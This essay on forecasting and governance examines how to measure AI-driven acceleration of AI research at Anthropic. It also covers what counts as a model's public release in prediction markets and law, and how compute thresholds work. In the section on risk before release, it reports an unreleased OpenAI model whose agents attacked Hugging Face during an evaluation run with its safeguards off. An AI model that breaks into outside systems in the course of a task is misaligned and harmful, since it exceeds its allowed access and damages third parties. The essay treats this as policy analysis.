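Measuring how much AI has sped up AI research is harder than measuring uplift in biology, because nobody can compare an AI company with an identical company that didn't use AI. Anthropic and Google still have thresholds that depend on this comparison. Anthropic has one because faster AI research could make every other dangerous capability develop very quickly.

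### Google's wording and Anthropic's

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for research and development (R&D) in machine learning. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

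Google gives no number for "substantially" and no period for "historical rates", and it doesn't say whether the progress is its own or the whole industry's. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. The acceleration level also depends on what people have already done with a model, so a new model that could double the pace of research wouldn't reach this level until its users had sped research up.

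Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a company-wide threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second route has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
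- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double" here means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, through more computing power and better algorithms. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a year at double speed must also multiply it by 81. A resolver who doubled the 9 instead would accept a factor of 18, which is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

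### The missing laboratory

Suppose Larkfield's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 20. Over the same period, the company bought more chips, hired more researchers and found a better training method. Nobody knows how fast the models would have improved if its researchers hadn't used AI. Rival companies can't serve as a control group, because they use AI too and differ from Larkfield in many other ways.

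A company can therefore compare its present pace with its past pace or with an estimate of what its pace would be without AI, and the two comparisons can give different answers. If Larkfield still gains 10 points a year, but would now gain only 5 without AI because the easy discoveries have run out, its pace is unchanged from the past but double what it would be without AI.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised its policy so that help from AI does not count towards the threshold if other factors cancel it out. It reasoned that the trend may continue if this cancelling persists, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. In the same note, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic had already reworded the threshold in April, so any forecast about it needs to specify which version it refers to.

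The revision helps outsiders a little, because one baseline is a past rate, which actually happened. But the policy still requires progress to be twice as fast as *both* baselines, and outsiders can't look up the other one, the rate without AI. If Larkfield would have sped up to 12 points a year without AI, the required rate is 24.

### From a share of the work to a speed

Most published figures describe how much of the work AI does, which isn't the same as how much faster the work goes. The two are linked by a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. If AI makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster, that part now takes *p/s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

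1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half the work on a project ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it finishes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast.

| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
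| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Anthropic has said that Claude writes over 80% of the code that the company merges into its software. In the table, *p* is a share of all the work, which also includes choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them, so the 80% figure doesn't imply the several-fold speed-up in the last row. If writing code used to take 30% of researchers' time and AI now does 80% of it instantly, *p* is 0.24 and the speed-up is 1.3. Even if coding used to take 60% of their time, the speed-up would be 1.9.

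Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. If half the work on a project becomes ten times faster but extra review adds a tenth of the original project time, the overall speed-up falls from about 1.8 times to about 1.5 times.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index grades work on a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4 ("leads"), the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude had reached this level for 26% of Anthropic's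 AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders can't check the records or the ratings.

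Accurate ratings wouldn't settle a twofold criterion either, because the index doesn't include how much faster AI makes each kind of work. If AI sped up only the 26% of work that it leads, the whole would be at most 1.35 times as fast, as the table shows. But most of the remaining work also involves AI, and its speed affects the total more. If the AI-led work is ten times as fast, 64% of the work is collaborative, and 10% is unchanged, the whole is 2.2 times as fast when the collaborative work doubles in speed, but 1.6 times as fast when the collaborative work is only 1.3 times as fast.

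The word "share" is also easy to misread, because the formula needs the share of time that the work took *before* AI. If 26% of today's working time went on tasks that AI had made ten times faster, and nothing else had changed, those tasks alone would once have taken 2.6 times as long as all of today's work. The overall speed-up would be 3.3, compared with 1.3 if the 26% referred to working time before AI.

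The formula simplifies by assuming that people do the same work in the same proportions, but a team that can produce code with little effort may run experiments it would never have tried otherwise. It also measures the speed of work, not the pace of progress. Twice as much research effort may produce less than twice the progress, for instance when every experiment has to wait for the same chips. Anthropic makes this point in its policy and warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not what it means by doubling the rate of progress.

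### Which output to count

One alternative is to measure output instead of shares, but the result then depends heavily on which output is counted, as two 2026 studies of software developers show. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, to 2.8 times the earlier level, but releases by only 30%. A question about whether AI had "doubled developers' output" would resolve yes for pull requests or coding activity and no for releases.

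The number of releases is closer to a measure of what users receive, but a company can split one release into three. None of these counts measures progress in AI. A researcher might submit twice as many code changes and still discover nothing, or find a much better training method by changing ten lines.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own output. According to Tom's Hardware, it reported an eightfold rise in code but conceded that lines of code are a poor proxy and that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, speaking only for himself, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If coding initially takes half the time, output can at most double. An eightfold rise would then suggest either that much of the code was of little use or that the other work wasn't a strict bottleneck.

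Asking staff how much AI speeds them up is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which each of 16 experienced programmers could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the slowdown figure is out of date. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

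Surveys have nevertheless played a large part in this debate. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain without explaining what that meant, and had published almost nothing about the survey behind it. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those answers very weak evidence too.

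### Six days in November

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It found that growth on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that progress on well-specified tasks was close to twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

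METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. A question asking whether AI *by itself* had doubled the rate of progress would therefore resolve no on METR's central estimates. Anthropic's policy is easier to satisfy on this point, because it requires only that the doubling be plausibly and substantially due to AI.

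It was less clear whether there had been a doubling in Anthropic's sense. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, but its interval extends well above 2. METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which matters because Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its *fastest* extended period without much help from AI. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier ones.

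The estimate also depended on which models were included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's earlier estimates were at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi concedes that if only public models were counted, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

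People who read the evidence and the policy that week reached different conclusions. On 6 November, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

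The next day Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both documents can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

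That is a fair reading of a policy that lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling, but it would have unpleasantly surprised a forecaster. The question "Will Anthropic state that it has met its threshold for AI research?" would have resolved yes on 10 November. The answer was still no for "Will Anthropic state that a released model has met it?" and for "Will Anthropic report that it has observed a sustained doubling of progress due to AI?", although many people would have treated the last question as the same as the first.

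### Evidence that an outsider could accept

Anthropic's filing is enough to settle the declaration question. It is weaker evidence that progress has actually doubled, because it rests partly on a forecast that outsiders can't examine. The company's incentives are mixed, since a faster pace might attract investors but also invites calls for regulation, and the policy ties stricter security and monitoring plans to the threshold.

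METR's assessment is better evidence on the factual question, since METR had access and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. Outsiders still have to take much of it on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

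A reader could reasonably conclude from this evidence that progress at Anthropic has accelerated a good deal and that AI is probably the main cause. But the range of 1.3 to 3 doesn't support a claim as exact as "at least double".

Public information alone supports even weaker conclusions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Selective publication can mislead even when every number is correct. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown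 calls, research group says*.

Regular reporting would help outsiders judge whether AI is speeding up research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures, including capital's share of research spending. If AI is replacing researchers, that share should rise as a company spends relatively more on computing and less on salaries. Outsiders could audit spending more easily than productivity, but the share would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger training runs.

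A company could also create a partial control group by giving a new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and making the others wait a month. This would show how much the newest model adds to the older ones, which is less than the total effect of AI. The waiting teams would also benefit from the others' discoveries, which would shrink the difference between the groups, but the result would still be stronger evidence than a poll on Slack.

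Until someone runs such an experiment, a question about the pace of progress is easier to settle if it leaves out the cause:

> Will an organisation independent of Anthropic publish an estimate in 2027 that Anthropic's models improved at least 2.0 times as fast over a 12-month period ending in 2027 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025? The organisation must have seen scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. The resolver uses the central estimate from the first qualifying publication, to one decimal place, and ignores descriptions such as "about twice". If nobody publishes a qualifying estimate by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

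The instruction about decimals matters because an estimate of 1.9, like METR's, would resolve the question as no even if it were reported as a doubling. A second question could cover the share of the acceleration that the organisation attributes to AI. Both questions depend on Anthropic granting access again, so the company being measured could void them by refusing.

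## "Publicly released": access, names and dates

Anyone can check whether a company has released a model by trying to use it, but the answer depends on what counts as a release. People use the word for very different amounts of access. Anthropic writes of "releasing" Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. CNA used the same verb when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers.

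### From internal use to open weights

Access to a model can widen in seven stages:

- Internal use: only the developer's staff, and AI agents working for them, can run the model.
- Selected partners: the developer chooses outside organisations and invites them. Mythos Preview reached its users this way, through a programme called Project Glasswing.
- Vetted customers: organisations apply and the developer checks each one. OpenAI does this for Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, which includes GPT-6 Cyber.
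- Waitlist: anyone can sign up, and the developer lets people in as capacity allows.
- Paid access: anyone who pays can start at once.
- General access: anyone can use the model, free or nearly free.
- Downloadable weights: anyone can copy the trained model and run it on their own machines.

Companies can skip stages or pause partway through one. GPT-6 Cyber went first to some Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow over several weeks. Companies can also return to an earlier stage. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it included the model in its subscriptions but announced that subscribers would need to buy usage credits for it from 23 June. Only the last stage, releasing the weights, is irreversible, because a developer can't recall copies.

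Different versions of one model can also be at different stages of release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5 and describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public but passes most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners. OpenAI planned a similar split for GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company promised a broadly available version soon but limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. A question about whether the public has access to a model therefore needs to specify the version.

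### Polymarket's wording, clause by clause

Polymarket uses much the same paragraph in many of its questions about new AI models. One example is *Claude Mythos released by…?*, a market copied on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket.

The model must be "launched and publicly accessible". An open beta, meaning an unfinished version that anyone may use, counts. The test is who has access, so a company can't avoid a "yes" by calling its product a preview. Suppose Larkfield opens a preview of a new model on its website on 1 June and publishes the weights on 1 July. The release date under Polymarket's rules is 1 June. Someone worried about criminals removing the model's safeguards would care more about 1 July, when people can alter their own copies, and would need a separate question.

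An "open rolling waitlist" also counts, which is generous because a company could sign up a million people and admit a hundred. Other question writers disagree about waitlists. Manifold's *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date* accepts a waitlist if it is open and "non-selective", while another Manifold market requires access without any waitlist.

A closed beta or "any form of private access" does not count. This clearly excludes Mythos Preview, but "private" is not defined. Anthropic planned a programme in which any cybersecurity organisation could apply for Mythos 5, but the company would choose whom to admit. Manifold's Claude 5 market handles this case better because it requires access "without individual vetting or invitation". It also lists cases that don't count, such as programmes for researchers and anonymous appearances on benchmarks.

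The company must also announce that the general public can use the model. A label on its official website is enough if the model is accessible, but a placeholder or a mistaken menu entry is not. The announcement requirement keeps leaks from counting. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Anyone could then download the model, but under Polymarket's wording Meta had not released it to the public.

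The deadline is in US Eastern Time, so an announcement in California at 10 p.m. on 30 June comes too late for a June market. Manifold's Claude 5 market was less clear, and a trader had to ask which time zone applied and whether "before 1 March" included that day. The answer was mainland US time, which covers four time zones, with an offer to cancel the question if that proved ambiguous.

Polymarket's paragraph doesn't specify price, country, safeguards or how long access must last. Kalshi, a US prediction market, addresses price by accepting a release limited to "a high-cost subscription tier", according to *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, Solflare's copy of Kalshi's rules. Manifold's Claude 5 market addresses country by ignoring bans in individual countries. None of the three sets a minimum length of access, which became important when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after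 its launch.

### "Deploy" and "placing on the market"

California's SB 53 counts a frontier model as deployed much earlier than prediction markets count it as publicly released. The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, even a single outside customer, to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It excludes access given primarily so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model.

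That exclusion matters for partner programmes. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners used its models to secure important software, which is ordinary use. If a partner mostly probed the model for weaknesses and reported back, the same access might count as evaluation. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what the partner did with the model, and perhaps what the contract said. The answer affects when a transparency report is due, because a developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model.

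In the EU's AI Act, "placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. As under California's law, the general public doesn't need to have access. But the supply has to reach the EU, so a model that only American companies can use may count as deployed under California's law without being on the EU market.

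Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*, an Italian news report from June, says the Glasswing programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including Italy. If an Italian organisation was using Mythos Preview in its business, Anthropic had probably placed the model on the EU market while prediction markets still treated it as unreleased.

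The split between Fable and Mythos complicates this. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations in the United States, again with one underlying model. On its own, Mythos 5.1 would not be on the European market. But if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Europe, a regulator could reasonably argue that the underlying model was on the market there. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it, which favours that argument, but it doesn't settle how many safeguards a company can change before it has a different model.

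### Five launches under four definitions

The table applies two market wordings and the two legal definitions to launches in 2026, leaving names aside. The second market wording, from Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026), counts a model as released if it is available for general public use, through developer API access (a connection that lets other software use the model) or in a major cloud company's catalogue. The last row is an invented case for comparison. The legal columns are interpretations of the definitions, since no court has ruled on these launches.

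| Model and access | Polymarket's usual wording | Manifold's Fable wording | "Deploy" in SB 53 | "Placing on the market" in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April: selected partners | No | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June: general public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June: selected partners | No | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably yes |
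| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September: a limited set of organisations at first | Not yet | Unclear | Probably yes | Depends on where they were |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November: vetted customers | No | Unclear | Yes | Depends on where they were |
| A Larkfield model that only Larkfield's staff use | No | No | No | Usually no |

The "unclear" entries come from a gap in Manifold's wording, which includes "developer API access" but doesn't require that the access be open to any developer. A partner who reaches Mythos 5 through an API is a developer with API access, so a private release would count if the wording were read literally. The gap didn't affect the Fable market, which resolved yes on 9 June, because Fable 5 was open to everyone.

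Astra's staged release could have made a question with a tight deadline hard to resolve. On 1 September OpenAI declined to say when the broad version would arrive. On 3 September it gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. A journalist could accurately have reported that day that OpenAI had released Astra, even though most people who wanted to use it still couldn't. A resolver needs the date on which the first paid plan opened, which is easy to miss when the launch announcement covers every stage.

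A release date doesn't show how long a model stayed available. Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, an article on a betting site, reports that a federal export-control directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The answer to "Will Anthropic release Fable 5 by 30 June?" is still yes, because the release happened, but the answer to "Will the public be able to use Fable 5 on 30 June?" is no. Anyone working out how long attackers had access to the model would need the dates of the gap as well as the release date.

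Polymarket responded sensibly to the suspension by opening another market on whether Anthropic would restore access to US customers by a given date. However, according to Struct's copy, the new rules described the model as Claude Fable 5, "also known as" Claude Mythos, even though traders had just been arguing over whether those two names meant the same thing.

### When Fable counted as Mythos

The argument began on 26 March, when Fortune reported a leak revealing that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. The next day, Polymarket opened a market on its release. Under the original rules, a model counted if its name included "Claude Mythos", or if Anthropic or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that it was the model in the leak. These rules seem careful because they allowed for a change of name before launch.

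Then Anthropic launched a public model called Fable and a restricted one called Mythos. Fanpage.it reports that shortly after the launch, Polymarket added a condition that any model Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class" would count. Anthropic describes Fable 5 that way. Nearly $3 million had been traded by then, and people who had bet on other dates were furious, objecting that Fable was far more limited than the model in the leak.

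They had a good case based on the wording of the rules. Fable 5's name doesn't include "Mythos". It also doesn't seem to be the leaked model, since *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes both June models as updates to Mythos Preview. The best textual argument for the other side is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so the public did receive a model that Anthropic called Mythos, though under another name. But the original rules did not mention a class of models, and adding one after the launch looks more like a change than a clarification.

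It is harder to say which answer better suited the question's purpose. If traders wanted to know when the public would get general Mythos-level ability, 9 June is a fair answer. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 never passed a request to the older model in more than 95% of sessions, and performed about as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, also treated the launch as the arrival of that class. But the leaked model was famous mainly for its hacking ability, and in Anthropic's tests the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, so "no" was closer to the truth if the question was about public access to dangerous hacking tools.

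The day after the launch, Fanpage.it wrote that it was still unclear who would be paid. Struct later showed the market for release by 9 June at 100% "yes", with about $1.2 million traded. In a related market on the exact day of release, traders were selling "10 June" for about a tenth of a cent, so they evidently expected 9 June to win. But these prices are not a formal ruling, and they don't show whether anyone formally challenged the result.

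Kalshi reached the opposite answer. Its market was on whether Anthropic would release "a model called Mythos" to the public, and Fable didn't have that name. Octagon, an automated market-analysis site, reports that the price of "yes" for a release before 1 August fell from 92% to 10% on the day of the launch. According to Hari, Kalshi settled the 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September deadlines as "no". Two people could have bet on the same forecast on different platforms, and one would have been paid while the other lost their stake.

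A resolver can apply Kalshi's rule by reading the product's name, but this means Anthropic's marketing department can determine the answer. Hari estimated in September that Anthropic had an 85% chance of launching another Mythos-tier model before January, but that only about one launch in four would give the public a model with the Mythos name. Together these give about 21%, close to the market price. Most of the doubt was about what the public version would be called, but a reader who saw only the 21% might conclude that traders doubted Anthropic's progress or its safeguards.

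Kalshi's rules also named the wrong company as the source for verifying outcomes. Solflare's copy of the Mythos market and its *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* both contain the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI", probably because someone reused text from a market on an OpenAI model. The mistake seems to have done no damage, since nobody would expect OpenAI to announce an Anthropic product, but a resolver who followed the rules literally would have had no usable source.

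Both platforms later wrote markets on the next "Mythos-class" model. Orrery's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 15, 2026?*, a copy of Polymarket's version, treats Fable 5 as a member of the class from the start. Kalshi's version counted models branded "Mythos" or "Fable" but excluded Fable 5. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Kalshi's new market paid "yes" within hours, while its older market on a public Mythos stayed open. Naming the class in advance worked well, but it depends on Anthropic keeping the label.

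### Version numbers

Fable 5 also seems to have counted as Claude 5. Under Polymarket's rules, which Accrue reproduces, a product qualified if it was explicitly named Claude 5 or recognised as the successor to Claude 4. Kalshi required "a model called Claude 5 or greater". Traders accepted "Claude Fable 5" despite the extra word in the name. Struct showed Polymarket's 30 June market at 100%, and Octagon lists several of Kalshi's Claude 5 contracts as resolved "yes" on 9 June. Kalshi therefore seems to have accepted Fable 5 as a Claude 5 while rejecting it as a Mythos. The two decisions are consistent, because one rule depended on the number in the name and the other on the word "Mythos", which the name lacked.

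Version numbers are a poor measure of progress. In Manifold's Claude 5 market, a commenter, apparently a bot, bet against a June release partly because Anthropic had been numbering its models in small steps. Anthropic could have called the same model Claude 4.9 without changing its capabilities.

Polymarket tried to allow for skipped numbers in its market on GPT-5.4. According to Struct, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 would also count as GPT-5.4, as would small, cheap variants, but a new flagship called GPT-6 would not. If OpenAI had gone straight from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6, people who correctly predicted a better model would have lost, but they would have won if it had released a minor "Nano" version. That rule makes sense for a bet on product names, but it would be a poor way to tell a regulator when stronger models will arrive.

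A question can describe what a model can do instead of naming it. The Manifold market that rules out waitlists is about when the public will get any company's model that matches Mythos Preview on at least three of five named coding benchmarks. Calling the model Fable wouldn't affect the answer. But only scores on each benchmark's official leaderboard count, not scores that companies report themselves. A model could be clearly better than Mythos Preview and never qualify because nobody submitted it.

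For a question about one particular model, the writer can refer to the underlying model and ignore its label:

> Will OpenAI make GPT-6 Cyber, or a version that it describes as the same underlying model, available to the general public under any name between 1 January and 30 June 2027 (UTC)? The model is available when any adult in the United States can start to use it, free or paid, without individual approval. Automatic identity checks do not count as approval. Waitlists do not count as availability until they admit everyone who signs up. Access must start within the period and last for at least seven days in a row. A version that refuses or redirects most requests for exploit development does not count. The resolver uses OpenAI's publications, then Reuters or the Associated Press. If none of these sources establishes such access by 31 July 2027, the answer is no.

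Under a rule like this, Fable 5's first three days in June would have been too short to count. Its release would have dated from 1 July without the safeguards clause, and would not have counted at all with it. That clause is the hardest part to settle because it needs a test for "most requests". A writer who mainly cares about access to the product can leave it out, but should then expect a company to satisfy the rule by releasing a version without the capabilities that made the model worrying.

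### Risk before release

Even a rule that identifies the right model and date only establishes when outsiders get access, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before outsiders had access to the models involved. The OpenAI model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so "no" would have been the correct answer in every market on its release while its agents were attacking the company.

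A released model may be safer than the same model inside the company. Axios reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, as part of its testing procedure, during the evaluation that led to the break-in. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI has a strong interest in making that claim, but the general point is plausible because developers often test models with safeguards off.

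Internal use can also last for months. Anthropic confirmed in March that the leaked Mythos model was already in early access testing, and the public couldn't use any model of that class until 9 June, 75 days after the leak. During that time staff could use such models for research, including research on later models. A forecaster interested in faster AI development would therefore learn more from the date staff began using a model than from its release date.

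California's SB 53 covers some of this period. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. These duties apply even if the company never deploys the model. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and forecasters can't use them to settle a question.

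The EU's treatment of internal use is less certain. A recital in the AI Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, suggests that a developer's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that drafts office memos would fit this exception, but one that writes most of the code for the company's next product might not. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release.

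Outsiders can ask about internal use directly only where companies disclose it. They could ask whether a company's system card will give the date staff first used the model without the public safeguards, and the number of days from then until release. They could also ask whether the company will report a serious incident involving a model that was unreleased at the time. Both are declaration questions, and a company can avoid a bad answer by publishing nothing.

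Without such disclosures, readers can easily mistake a drop in the forecast probability of release for good news. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety measures, which temporarily reduced outsiders' access. If a developer delays a model but keeps using it internally, a release by the deadline becomes less likely, while the model runs for longer without its public safeguards.

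## Numbers in place of judgement

Replacing "critical" or "meaningful" with a measured quantity may avoid these arguments, because if a law applies to every model above a stated number, nobody has to decide how hardened a target is. But the number is only a proxy for the harm, so the drafter has to choose something measurable and hope that it rises and falls with the danger. How well it does so is its construct validity, a term psychologists use for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A typing test has good construct validity for typing speed but poor validity for writing quality.

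The quantities that are easiest to measure tend to be the least closely linked to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of mass deaths, is the most directly linked to harm, but AI has no accident data like that used to set aviation's limits. A limit on computing power is easy to check but is only "an imperfect proxy for risk". Capability thresholds fall between the two, which is why most companies use them.

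### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26.

Developers can count their own operations, but many don't publish the total, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways:

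- compute ≈ number of chips × training time × rated speed × share of that speed achieved
- compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter.

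Microsoft has published enough about one model to try the first method. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days, which is about 5.3 × 10^10 processor-seconds. Each processor has a rated speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If Microsoft achieved 40% of that speed, training took about 5 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's line and about half of California's. But the chips run twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. If Microsoft used those instead, the total is just over 10^26, which passes California's line, though it would fall below that line if Microsoft achieved only 30% of the rated speed. "GB200" is also Nvidia's name for a module containing two of these processors, so an outsider who misread the count could be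 wrong by another factor of two.

Observers could use the second method as a check if Microsoft disclosed how much text it trained MAI-Base-2 on. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for each token, so training it takes about 4.8 × 10^11 operations per token. Training would cross the EU's threshold after about 21 trillion tokens and California's after about 208 trillion.

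Outsiders can therefore be confident only about models far from a threshold. California also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that finished pretraining below 10^26 operations could cross the threshold months afterwards. Exame reported in October that this later training was still under way for MAI-Base-2.

Compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A fixed threshold then misses small models that may be dangerous and covers large ones that are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

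A second trigger can catch some of what the filter misses. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to demand better evidence from papers claiming that a powerful model is safe. Their rule covers any model above either legal threshold, and any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, whatever the model's size or the result. A developer therefore can't avoid the rule by training a dangerous model just under the threshold or by playing down what a test found, but could still avoid it by not running the test.

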